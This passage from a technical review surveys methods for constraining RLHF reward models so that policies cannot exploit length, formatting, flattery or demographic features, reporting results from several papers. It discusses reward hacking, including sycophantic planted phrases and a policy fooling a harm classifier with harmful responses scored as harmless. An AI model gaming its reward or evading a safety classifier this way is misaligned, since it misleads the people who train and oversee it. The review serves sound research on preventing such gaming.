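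The constraint must be written so that violations can't cancel each other out when averaged. *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2022) defines each constraint through a function that is zero when the constraint holds and negative when it doesn't, so an average of zero means there are no violations. For invariance, the squared difference (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))² works similarly, except that violations make it positive. Its average can be zero only if every difference is zero.

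Exact invariance may also be too strict. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, note that putting an answer in quotation marks preserves its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, which could justify a lower score. They therefore mostly test the weaker property that the reward model still prefers the same response after both responses in a pair undergo the same change.

Monotonicity is a one-sided version of invariance, in which increasing a good attribute must not lower the reward if the answer is otherwise the same. Wang (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, gives "do not penalize good attributes" as an example of an ethical principle with this form. Most of the difficulty is in keeping everything else the same. Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, require the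 effect to hold for every combination of the other variables. This is easy to state for a table of medical records, but two natural answers almost never differ in only one respect, so a designer usually has to create such pairs by editing.

A priority ordering needs more than one score. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, infer such orderings from people's choices, with medical decisions as their examples, but their formula also suits an ordering that a designer simply states. With safety first and helpfulness second, it reads

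P(y₁ preferred) = P(y₁ safer) + P(about equally safe) · P(y₁ more helpful).

Here P(y₁ safer) = σ(α(s₁ − s₂ − ε)), where s₁ and s₂ are the safety scores, ε is the smallest difference that counts, and α sets how consistent the choices are. Helpfulness has the same kind of formula. With α = 5 and ε = 1, if y₁ and y₂ are equally safe and y₁ is two points more helpful, y₁ wins about 99% of the time. If y₁ is also two points less safe, it wins less than 1% of the time, whether it is two points more helpful or twenty.

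A weighted sum of the two scores does not generally give safety strict priority, because a large enough lead in helpfulness can outweigh lower safety. Policy training needs a single number, however, and sometimes one can preserve the strict ordering. If safety comes in whole-number levels and helpfulness runs from 0 to 10, then 11 · safety + helpfulness reproduces the ordering exactly. No single score can represent a strict priority when both qualities vary continuously.

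### Where to put the constraint

Changing the labels, as in the four-pair example, makes only the training targets satisfy the constraint exactly, and only on average over the chosen pairs. The designer can instead skip the refit and subtract the length penalty directly, scoring each response by r(x, y) − 0.753 · long(y), where long(y) is 1 for long responses and 0 otherwise. This keeps the penalty on length, whereas a refitted network might penalize lists instead. The average on the four pairs is then exactly 60%, but the same penalty might produce 50% or 70% on other pairs.

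A penalty on the scores works without any projection. For an invariance, training adds w · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))² to the loss for each edited pair. The weight w can be fixed in advance or learned. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the learned version for a classifier that should give the same verdict on paraphrases. After each training step, the multiplier changes by

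λ ← max(0, λ + η · violation),

where η is a small step size. The violation is positive when the model breaks the constraint and negative when it has room to spare, so the multiplier grows for as long as the model breaks the constraint and can shrink afterwards. This adds one number per constraint and leaves the network's design unchanged.

Penalties act only on the examples that training includes. *DIM* (2025), a paper on monotonic networks, criticizes earlier penalties for controlling the slope only locally and for needing careful tuning. Wu and colleagues found only partial compliance when they penalized score differences between responses and their paraphrases, then tested the reward model on many kinds of superficial change. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, these changes lowered the accuracy of an ordinary reward model by 16.6 points and that of the penalized model by 8.7. But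 paraphrases alone, which the penalty targeted, still lowered the penalized model's accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary one. On easier chat comparisons, the penalty reduced the drop caused by paraphrases from 5.0 points to 1.4.

Checking the trained network is one way to turn a penalty into a guarantee. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) trains with a monotonicity penalty, formally checks the whole input range for violations, and repeats with a larger penalty until the network passes. The check is too slow for networks with many inputs, including reward models built from language models.

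Adding training pairs is the simplest option because it requires no change to the training code. To teach a reward model that padding is worthless, a designer can pair each answer with a padded copy and label the pair a tie. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss on a tie is log(2 cosh(Δ/2)), which is close to log 2 + Δ²/8 when Δ is small. Tied pairs therefore act much like a squared penalty whose weight depends on how many the designer adds. That weight does not increase if the model still violates the constraint. Wu and colleagues also tried adding paraphrased examples to the training data. On the difficult chat comparisons, this reduced the loss of accuracy from 16.6 points to 12.9, a smaller improvement than the penalty produced.

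Only the architecture can make a constraint hold for every input. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network g whose slope in each input always lies between −λ and λ, which they ensure by limiting the size of its weights. They then add λ times each input that should have a positive effect:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the chosen inputs).

The slope of f in those inputs lies between 0 and 2λ, so f can never decrease as they increase. The construction alone guarantees this, so it also holds far from the training data. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have used such networks to decide in real time which particle collisions to record.

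A reward model for text takes words as input, not the number of factual errors, so the constraint can't be applied to that number directly. A designer could have another model count the errors and feed the count to a small monotonic model that produces the final score. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) tests small models of this kind for predicting evaluators' preferences, including sums of decision trees in which every tree is monotonic. With this design, the guarantee covers only the measured number of errors, so an error that the counting model misses isn't reflected in the final score.

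Exact invariance is sometimes much easier to get. If a program removes all formatting before the reward model scores a response, two responses that differ only in formatting become the same input and must receive the same score. However, the model can then no longer reward a table where a table helps. This method doesn't work for length, because no program can remove information about a text's length while keeping the whole text.

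Averaging is a weaker substitute when a feature can't be removed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies reward models that judge a robot's progress from video and a written instruction. Rewording the instruction changed their scores. Averaging each score over several wordings helped, but noticeable inconsistencies remained and each score took several queries. Penalizing the variance in scores across wordings during training made the models more consistent and more accurate, without extra queries at scoring time.

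### Which pairs, and what number?

The effect of a constraint on an average depends on which set of pairs is averaged. Bellare and colleagues distinguish constraints on each example from constraints on a whole dataset. If the 60% limit applied to each of the four pairs separately, all four probabilities would become 0.6, and they would no longer show that the model was much more confident about the first pair than the fourth. Applying the limit to the average of the whole set keeps the pairs in order, from 0.81 down to 0.41.

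Applying a limit to groups of pairs falls between applying it to the whole dataset and applying it to each pair. Suppose the first two pairs answer essay questions and the last two answer factual ones. If the same limit applies to each group separately, the penalty on long responses becomes 1.37 for essays and 0.22 for factual answers. This is the right result if the reward model overrates length mainly in essays, but if essays do benefit from length, the designer should have set a different limit for each group. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) constrains individual examples when fine-tuning language models. It requires the preferred response in every example to be more probable than the rejected ones by a set margin, and gives each example its own multiplier.

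Choosing the bound b is harder, because the right value is often unknown. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) had this problem in *Prior Knowledge Integration for Neural Machine Translation using Posterior Regularization*. One of their aims was to make a translation system translate every part of a sentence, but their measure of coverage varied so much between sentences that no single bound suited them all.

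Their solution was to drop the bound and replace the set of allowed distributions with a single target distribution proportional to exp(γ · φ), whose weights γ they learned together with the translation model. This improved translations more than explicit bounds did. For reward models, it could defeat the purpose of the constraint, because training moves γ towards whatever the model already does. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores, the target distribution would shift towards long answers too.

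Another of their features suggests a safer approach. They controlled length with the ratio of a translation's length to the length expected from the source sentence, inverting the ratio when it exceeded 1. A translation of the expected length scores 1 whether the source sentence has five words or fifty, so the same bound can apply to every sentence. Huang and colleagues instead let the bound depend on the input. A reward model's designer could likewise let long responses win more often on prompts that ask for detail.

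A bound can be estimated from a small labelled sample, as in earlier work that Ganchev and colleagues mention, but the estimate has to be quite precise. If long responses win 60 out of 100 carefully judged pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. In the four-pair example with β = 0.1, a bound of 70% gives a charge of 0.27, which would make long responses about 15 times rarer relative to short ones under the optimal policy. A bound of 50% gives a charge of 1.20, which would make them about 160,000 times rarer. With 1,000 judged pairs, the uncertainty shrinks to about three points either way.

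### When constraints conflict

A constraint may contradict the comparisons. Altendorf and colleagues point out that when the data contradict a monotonicity constraint, the best permitted fit ignores the feature. If judges tend to prefer padded answers and the designer declares that padding must never raise the score, the reward model will give padding no effect. To make padding lower the score, the designer must add a margin, such as "each useless paragraph lowers the score by at least 0.2".

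Margins add up along a chain of comparisons, so a set of constraints can have no solution. Altendorf and colleagues worked with probabilities, which can't differ by more than one. In a chain of four comparisons, each with a margin of 0.3, the two ends would have to differ by 1.2. Rewards have no such limit, but the same arithmetic applies to the win probabilities derived from them.

Constraints that are compatible in principle can still conflict during training. Huang and colleagues fitted a curve to noisy data that covered only part of its range, and required it to stay above one line, stay below another and never decrease. They tried an existing method that gives each constraint a fixed weight. In five of the six settings they tried, the curve decreased at more than 80 of the 200 test points. Raising the weight on the constraint against decreasing to eight fixed that, but the curve then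 rose above the upper line at 67 points.

Their own method updated the weights automatically, much like the learned multiplier above, and satisfied all three constraints. The final weights were about 4, 14 and 6, which anyone would have been unlikely to guess. The average squared error was 0.005, compared with 0.23 without constraints, because the constraints supplied information where there were no data.

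Automatic weights can't help if the constraints are incompatible. Suppose a designer wants long responses to win at most 60% of the time and responses that cite sources to win at least 80%, but in the available pairs the long responses are exactly the ones that cite sources. Both multipliers would grow forever. Slack makes the problem solvable, but the constraints may then have no effect. With equal penalties for violating either rule, any win rate between 60% and 80% has the same total penalty, and the projection picks the one nearest to the model's own prediction. A model that started at 75% would therefore stay at 75%.

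## Which constraints have been tried on reward models, and what did they gain?

Apart from rules and rubrics written in words, most constraints researchers have tried on reward models concern a feature that a program can measure or label, such as a response's length, a stock phrase or a demographic group. Most methods for imposing these constraints add a penalty to the loss, others add training pairs, and few project labels as posterior regularization does.

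The tests differ in how strongly they optimize the corrected reward. Some authors trained a policy against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Others only picked the best of a few sampled responses, or had the reward model relabel pairs of responses for direct preference optimization (DPO). When DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, the policy doesn't search for new ones that the reward model overrates.

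### Early corrections for length

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a main reward model with seven billion parameters alongside a second one, with 560 million, to capture length. They gave the small model a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input, so it could learn little beyond crude patterns such as length. Their method, called a product of experts, combines the two models' outputs to fit the comparisons, then discards the small model before policy training.

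The main model should learn little of what the small one already explains. If the two scores are added, the push to raise the chosen response above the rejected one is 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen response's combined lead. The push is 0.50 when the lead is zero and falls to 0.12 if the small model gives the chosen response a two-point lead for being longer.

PPO against an ordinary reward model made an Alpaca-based policy's answers 34% longer. With the corrected reward model, the increase was 14%, and human annotators gave the resulting policy a 57% win rate over the one trained with the ordinary model, counting ties as half. However, the rank correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model, and from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. Length is not specified as the target in training, so the method relies on length being the easiest thing for a small network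 with blurred input to learn.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, named the target explicitly. Their reward model has two output layers, or heads, on one shared network. The sum of the two scores, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, has to fit the comparisons. Training also minimizes

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length),

so one head learns to track length and the other learns not to. A further penalty keeps the two heads' weight vectors at right angles. The quality head could satisfy both penalties by shrinking its weights to zero, so the researchers normalize the weights to rule that out. Only the quality head scores responses during policy training.

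Chen and colleagues trained the ODIN reward model on 22,065 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. On a separate test set from the same source, the rank correlation between its reward and length was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1%. They then trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm, and compared the best quality that each method reached at each average length. ODIN produced better policies at all but the shortest lengths, even though the ordinary reward models were used with length penalties, reward clipping and a larger search over settings. Eight college students who rated answers of similar average length also preferred the ODIN policies.

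ODIN's reward model still favored the longer of two answers, even though its rewards had almost no correlation with length. When judges had preferred the shorter response, ODIN scored that response higher only 45% of the time, compared with 39% for the ordinary model. The correlation is calculated across responses to many different prompts, so it can be near zero even if the model favors longer responses within pairs.

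### Links that are not a straight line

A correlation coefficient can also miss a curved relationship. If rewards rise with length up to 100 words and then fall symmetrically, the correlation can be zero, but a policy still gains reward by moving towards 100 words. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method that learns the shape of the relationship. The method first trains an ordinary reward model, which has the length bias. It then trains a small network to predict that model's reward from the response's length alone. Finally, it trains the reward model on the comparisons again, with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. This last stage alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the small network can fit whatever relationship with length remains.

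The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens (words or parts of words), then flattened and sometimes dipped. A fixed penalty per token would therefore penalize short answers too little or long ones too much.

Both papers report accuracy separately for pairs where judges preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. These accuracies and the share of each kind of pair determine how often each reward model picks the longer response. Judges preferred the longer response in 66% of the OpenAssistant pairs and 58% of the pairs that Zhao and colleagues used, which came from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses (HH). The HH rows are for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B.

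| Data and reward model | Accuracy when judges preferred the longer | Accuracy when judges preferred the shorter | Model picks the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| OpenAssistant, ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |
| HH, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| HH, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| HH, bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

Bias fitting is the only method in the table that brings the reward model's win rate for longer responses down to the judges' own rate. The result would also meet a 60% limit on that win rate, although nobody imposed one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%.

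Zhao and colleagues did not test PPO because it is computationally demanding and sensitive to settings. When the reward model chose the best of eight responses, the length-controlled win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%. This metric adjusts an AI judge's verdicts for its bias toward long answers. With DPO, the win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, and the average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174. Both tests involve only mild optimization against the reward model. Best-of-8 moves the policy by a KL divergence of only about 1.2, and the DPO run used the reward model only to relabel 8,000 existing pairs.

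Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replaced correlation with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only when the two are independent. It is hard to compute, so they penalize an upper bound. A small classifier looks at the reward model's internal representations of two responses and guesses which one is longer. The penalty is

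average of log q(bᵢ | Hᵢ) − average of log q(bⱼ | Hᵢ),

where Hᵢ is the representation of pair i, bᵢ is its true label, bⱼ is a label drawn from the same batch, and q is the classifier's probability. If the representation reveals nothing about length, the true label is no easier to guess than a borrowed one, and the penalty is zero.

The correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark fell only from 0.53 to 0.47, but 0.47 was the lowest of the methods compared. The ordinary reward model had learned to reward length even though the chosen responses in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. After PPO with the constrained reward model, a Llama 3.1 policy averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, up from 62.8% before training. With a popular open reward model instead, it averaged 63.3%.

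The same penalty also reduced a bias toward formatting. Li and colleagues planted false labels in about 2% of the training data, marking text with bold or a list as better than the same text without it. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5%. With the penalty, the rates were 51% and 52%. This experiment and a similar one with a flattering phrase tested only the reward model, so only the length result shows how the penalty affects a policy.

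### Counterfactual invariance

The methods so far remove a statistical link between a score and a feature. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, started from a stronger requirement. Let Z be the unwanted feature, and let T(z) be the prompt and response as they would have been if Z had taken the value z. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′.

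For length, this means that an answer would receive the same score if it were shorter or longer but otherwise unchanged. Training on this condition directly would require counterfactual pairs of answers that differ only in length, and it is very hard to say what a 100-word answer would have been at 50 words.

The researchers therefore looked for a consequence of invariance that they could check with ordinary data. They drew a causal graph in which one part of the text is unaffected by Z and statistically independent of it. An invariant reward can depend only on that part, so it must also be independent of Z. If Z is length, long and short responses should have the same distribution of scores.

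To enforce this, they sort responses into M bins by length, or by whichever feature is unwanted, and minimize

ordinary loss + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m and the sum runs over all pairs of bins. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest gap between two distributions' averages that any function in a chosen family of smooth functions can find. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The penalty therefore goes beyond an ordinary expectation constraint, which would match only the average reward in each bin.

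Wang and colleagues stress that independence is only a necessary condition for invariance, so it narrows the set of reward models that training can produce but doesn't guarantee an invariant one. Suppose that lengthening an answer raises its score from 0 to 1 on half of all prompts and lowers it from 1 to 0 on the other half. In both bins, half the responses score 0 and half score 1, so the penalty is zero even though every score depends on length. A policy could learn to write long answers to the first kind of prompt and short answers to the second.

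Even the necessity depends on the causal graph being right. If better answers in the data also tend to be longer, an ideal reward model would give long answers higher scores on average, and the method would penalize that difference. Li and colleagues similarly argue that the method can suppress real differences between groups of responses. Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional version, which matches the distributions separately for chosen and rejected responses.

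### Four tests after policy training

Wang and colleagues ran PPO in all four of their tests, starting each time from Llama-3 8B.

The sycophancy test used 1,727 examples. Each prompt gave a question and the user's tentative answer. The chosen response opened with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of pairs, and the rejected response did in the other 20%. After PPO, the researchers sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

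| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Matching all responses | 62.6% |
| Matching chosen and rejected responses separately | 19.8% |

The design of the data probably explains why the conditional version did so much better. An ideal reward model would ignore the phrase and give chosen responses 1 and rejected ones 0. It would average 0.8 on responses with the phrase and 0.2 on those without it, so the unconditional penalty pushes training away from this model. The conditional penalty compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses, so the ideal model satisfies it exactly.

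The measure exaggerates the improvement, though. A policy that used the phrase in 97% of its answers to every prompt would use it in all 50 answers on only about 22% of prompts, so a result of 19.8% is compatible with a policy that still uses the phrase most of the time. The user's tentative answer was also correct in the template, so the test measures reliance on a planted phrase, not a tendency to endorse false claims.

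To test the penalty's effect on length, Wang and colleagues trained many policies on the Alpaca dataset with different settings. Both versions gave a better trade-off between length and win rate than an ordinary reward model with a deduction for longer responses. When the reward models ranked 50 responses to the same prompt, a heavier penalty moved shorter responses up the ranking.

The concept test used reviews of restaurants, films and shoes. The researchers filtered the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, and then measured how much mentioning the concept shifted the policy's verdict. For "price" in restaurant reviews, the conditional version cut the shift from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy on reviews that mention price from 71% to 99%. On film reviews, it cut the average shift from 18.2 to 6.2, but accuracy fell from 74% to 58%. That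 isn't far above random guessing, which would also remove the bias. The unconditional version reduced the shift on film reviews less, to 11.7, but raised accuracy to 88%.

The discrimination test used about 35,000 comparisons that mention demographic attributes, sorted into 60 bins. The researchers asked the policies for decisions, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant, and estimated how much age, race and gender affected the answers. The average effect was 0.121 with an ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional version and 0.058 with the unconditional one. However, when prompts only implied gender, its effect rose from 0.181 to 0.264 under the conditional version. Neither version did best on all four tests, so a designer would have to choose between them for each feature.

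### Fairness between groups

Fairness research supplies the closest match to the expectation constraints described earlier. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, divide the comparisons into demographic groups. For each group i, they compute qᵢ, the average probability that the reward model assigns to the response people preferred. The simplest of their three constraints is

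|q₁ − qᵢ| ≤ γᵢ for every other group i,

so the model must agree with human choices about equally strongly in each group. A second version applies the limit separately to pairs that the model ranks correctly and incorrectly, and a third applies it within each level of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. Each limit has its own learned multiplier.

Comparing every group with group 1 keeps the number of constraints small but allows larger gaps between the other groups. If every group is within 0.02 of group 1, two other groups can still differ by 0.04. The researchers also bound the violation on new data drawn from the same source. Part of that bound shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, so it is ten times larger when that group has 100 comparisons than when it has 10,000.

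On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes, Gemma-2-2B's bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with the constraint. Accuracy on those questions fell only slightly, from 63.9% to 63.2%. The baseline was the original language model rather than an unconstrained reward model trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the constraint.

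Choi and colleagues also present a theorem that a policy trained on the constrained reward will be at least as fair, up to a small error, as one trained on an unconstrained reward with the same KL penalty. Their benchmarks test this claim only weakly, because the reward model either picked among the given answers or reranked ten sampled responses.

*Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models* (2025) proposes minimizing the mutual information between reward scores and sensitive categories, including expert-defined harm categories. It uses adversarial training, in which one network tries to recover the category from the score while the reward model learns to prevent it. *GUARD* describes this objective as a minimax game.

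The resulting reward models were nearly neutral on two benchmarks of social stereotypes, and fairness improved across 19 categories of a safety dataset. Disparities on HH also shrank after PPO, which added a curiosity reward to keep the policy exploring. Full independence from harm categories is a debatable goal, since a designer may want responses to some kinds of dangerous requests to score lower on average.

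### Tying the reward to the prompt

Apart from the product of experts, all of these methods need someone to name the unwanted feature in advance. An alternative is to require the reward to depend on how well a response fits its prompt, which should weaken the effect of any feature unrelated to the prompt.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) imposes this requirement through extra training pairs. For each prompt and its two responses, the method borrows four responses from two other prompts. It then adds eight pairs in which a response to the prompt should beat a borrowed one, and six pairs of borrowed responses labelled as ties. These labels rank a plain answer to the right question above a long, well-formatted answer to the wrong one. The researchers kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got noticeably wrong, which expanded the training set from 700,000 comparisons to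 2.4 million.

Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came mainly from difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained with DPO on the new model's labels had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for the ordinary model and 48.3% for ODIN. Its answers were also 29% shorter than with the ordinary model. Choosing the best of 64 responses gave a similar gain, from 40.5% to 62.8%. Leaving out the ties changed little, so most of the benefit came from the pairs of relevant and irrelevant answers.

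Liu and colleagues also planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 10% of the chosen responses. They then added it at random to sampled answers and used each reward model to select the best one. The robust model selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. But the added pairs cannot rule out every such shortcut. A reward model could learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic and still reward it when both answers are relevant, as they are in nearly every real comparison.

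Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure relevance directly. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a response. Each training prompt has four responses by different writers or models, so that quirks of style average out and the shared intention remains. The squared reconstruction error, s, is lower when a response reflects its prompt more closely. The reward model then minimizes

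−log σ((r_c − r_r) + k · (s_c − s_r)),

where c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses and k is a weight. If the chosen response has the lower error, the second term is negative, and the reward gap must grow to fit the comparison equally well. With enough data and a flexible model, the result is the ordinary reward minus k · s. The decoder is needed only during training.

The decoder ranked an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance at distinguishing the responses people had chosen from those they had rejected. The error therefore adds information that the labels lack, but is little help in judging which of two sensible answers is better.

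RewardBench accuracy for a nine-billion-parameter model rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for the researchers' adaptation of Liu and colleagues' method. On a test with long and short versions of the same answers, the reward model scored 48.0%, up from 24.6%, where 50% means no length bias. The effect on selected responses was small. With best-of-8 sampling, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and answers became 3% shorter.

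Safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. A refusal reflects a harmful prompt less closely than a helpful answer does, so the constraint works against the refusal, which is the correct response. Lu and colleagues turn the constraint off for the roughly 7% of training pairs in which the chosen response has a much higher error than the rejected one, but this only partly solves the problem.

### Where the authors checked

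The table covers only the work in the original papers, though later re-evaluations have tested some of the published corrections on other policies. "Compliance" means evidence that the reward model or the policy had the stated property, not evidence that answers were better in general.

| Source | Property | Mechanism | Where compliance was measured | Policy trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Length does not raise the score | A small second network absorbs length | HH test responses; policy outputs | Yes, PPO |
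| Chen and colleagues | Same | Two heads, one uncorrelated with length | OpenAssistant test pairs; policy outputs | Yes, PPO and ReMax |
| Zhao and colleagues | Same, including curved links | Penalty on a fitted length curve | HH test pairs; best-of-8 and policy outputs | Yes, DPO only |
| Li and colleagues | Length, flattery and format do not affect the score | Penalty on a bound on mutual information | Benchmarks and altered test pairs; policy outputs for length | Yes, PPO and DPO, for length only |
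| Wang and colleagues | Counterfactual invariance to a named feature | Matching reward distributions across bins | Policy outputs in all four tests; rankings of sampled responses for length | Yes, PPO |
| Choi and colleagues | Equal agreement with human choices across groups | Expectation constraints with learned multipliers | Multiple-choice answers; reranked responses | No, in the benchmark tests |
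| *Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees* | Score independent of sensitive categories | Adversarial penalty on mutual information | Stereotype and safety benchmarks; disparity after PPO | Yes, PPO |
| Liu and colleagues | Features unrelated to the prompt do not affect the score | Extra pairs with responses to other prompts | Planted phrase in best-of-n; length of policy outputs | Yes, DPO only |
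| Lu and colleagues | Score reflects the prompt's intention | Reconstruction error added to the loss | Rewritten test pairs; length of best-of-8 outputs | No |

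## When does a constraint behave like a reward?

Most of the corrections described so far change the reward model but not policy training. A designer can also add the constraint to policy training, either as a penalty or as a limit on what the policy does. *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) showed that these options are closely related, because the projection step of posterior regularization is the same mathematical problem as policy optimization with a KL penalty.

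### One problem under two names

Hu and colleagues write a constraint as a function f(x) that is higher when an output x fits the designer's knowledge better. They look for a distribution q that scores well on f but stays close to the model p. In policy training, the reward r takes the place of f, and the reference policy π₀ takes the place of p. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning has the same form but learns the reward from demonstrations.

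| | Posterior regularization | Policy training with a KL penalty | Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | model p | reference policy π₀ | uniform |
| Score | constraint function f | reward r | reward R, learned from demonstrations |
| Objective | minimize KL(q ‖ p) − α · E_q[f] | minimize KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/β) · E_π[r] | choose the R that makes the demonstrations most likely |
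| Resulting distribution | q* ∝ p · exp(αf) | π* ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β) | q ∝ exp(αR) |

The first two columns become identical when α = 1/β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that fine-tuning a network on the reference policy's responses, each weighted by exp(r/β), minimizes KL(π* ‖ π). Posterior regularization refits its model to q* in the same way. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(π ‖ π*). A flexible enough network reaches π* with either objective.

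Posterior regularization projects again from the refitted model in each round, while policy training usually keeps the reference policy π₀ fixed. If developers replaced π₀ with the optimal policy after every round, ten rounds at β = 1 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. In posterior regularization, the likelihood of the data counteracts this buildup in each round.

### Learning the constraint

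Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to reward. It assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy and adjusts the parameters of R along the gradient

α · (average of ∇R over demonstrations − average of ∇R over q).

Each step raises the demonstrations' scores relative to those of the outputs that q currently favors. Hu and colleagues learned f with the same rule, using q* from the first column in place of q.

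They tested it on generating a picture of a person in a new pose. The constraint used a second network to label body parts in the generated picture and the true one, and scored how well the labels matched. People compared pictures from three models in 200 cases and ranked the model without the constraint best in 3%, the one with a fixed constraint in 12%, and the one with a learned constraint in 77%. The fixed version probably did badly because its body-part network was trained on a different set of photographs.

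The data a constraint learns from affects how well it works. In a second experiment, on filling gaps in film reviews, the researchers also tried adjusting f to raise its average score on the model's own outputs. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts test sentences better, then rose from 30.3 to 31.3. When f learned from real sentences by the rule above, perplexity fell to 28.7. A constraint learned this way is in effect a reward model trained on demonstrations instead of comparisons, so it can also be wrong about outputs unlike its training data.

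### A fixed multiplier

Hu and colleagues set no bound on their constraint and give it a fixed weight, which turns it into an ordinary reward. In the original version of posterior regularization, the constraint is not an ordinary reward, because the designer sets a bound b and the projection computes the multiplier needed to meet it.

Suppose the designer wants to limit a quantity φ and subtracts λφ from the reward, with λ fixed. The optimal policy is then proportional to π₀ · exp((r − λφ)/β), and −λφ is one more reward term. An extra unit of φ increases the total reward whenever it adds more than λ to r, so the policy can trade φ against the other terms. If φ is a learned score, such as a harm classifier's output, the policy can also over-optimize it by producing harmful responses that the classifier scores as harmless.

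Suppose the reference policy writes long responses half the time, and the reward model gives every long response one point more than every short one. The designer wants at most 60% of responses to be long. If φ is 1 for long responses and 0 for short ones, the odds of a long response under the optimal policy are exp((1 − λ)/β). At β = 1, a penalty of λ = 0.595 gives exactly 60%. If the designer keeps that penalty and lowers β to 0.1, the share of long responses rises to 98%. To bring it back to 60%, the designer has to raise λ to 0.959.

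Stronger optimization also leaves less room for error in setting the penalty λ. To keep the share of long responses between 55% and 65%, the designer can choose any λ from 0.38 to 0.80 at β = 1, but only from 0.938 to 0.980 at β = 0.1. With no KL penalty, the policy produces only long responses if λ is below 1 and only short ones if λ is above 1.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue from similar cases that fixed weights are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought the average to 70% itself. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. An adaptive multiplier reached the 70%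 target for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, but every attempt requires a full training run.

They also give an example in which no fixed weight works, because the weighted objective is always best at one of two extremes and the right answer lies between them. If the policy can choose any probabilities, adding a KL penalty avoids this problem by making the objective strictly concave. The right fixed weight then exists, but the designer does not know it in advance. A real network's objective is not concave in its parameters, so such a weight may not exist.

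Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences with no clear threshold. Many style preferences are like this, so a fixed length penalty may be reasonable when nobody can say how long answers should be.

### A limit on the policy

The alternative is to state the limit in the policy's own training problem:

maximize E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E_π[φ] ≤ b.

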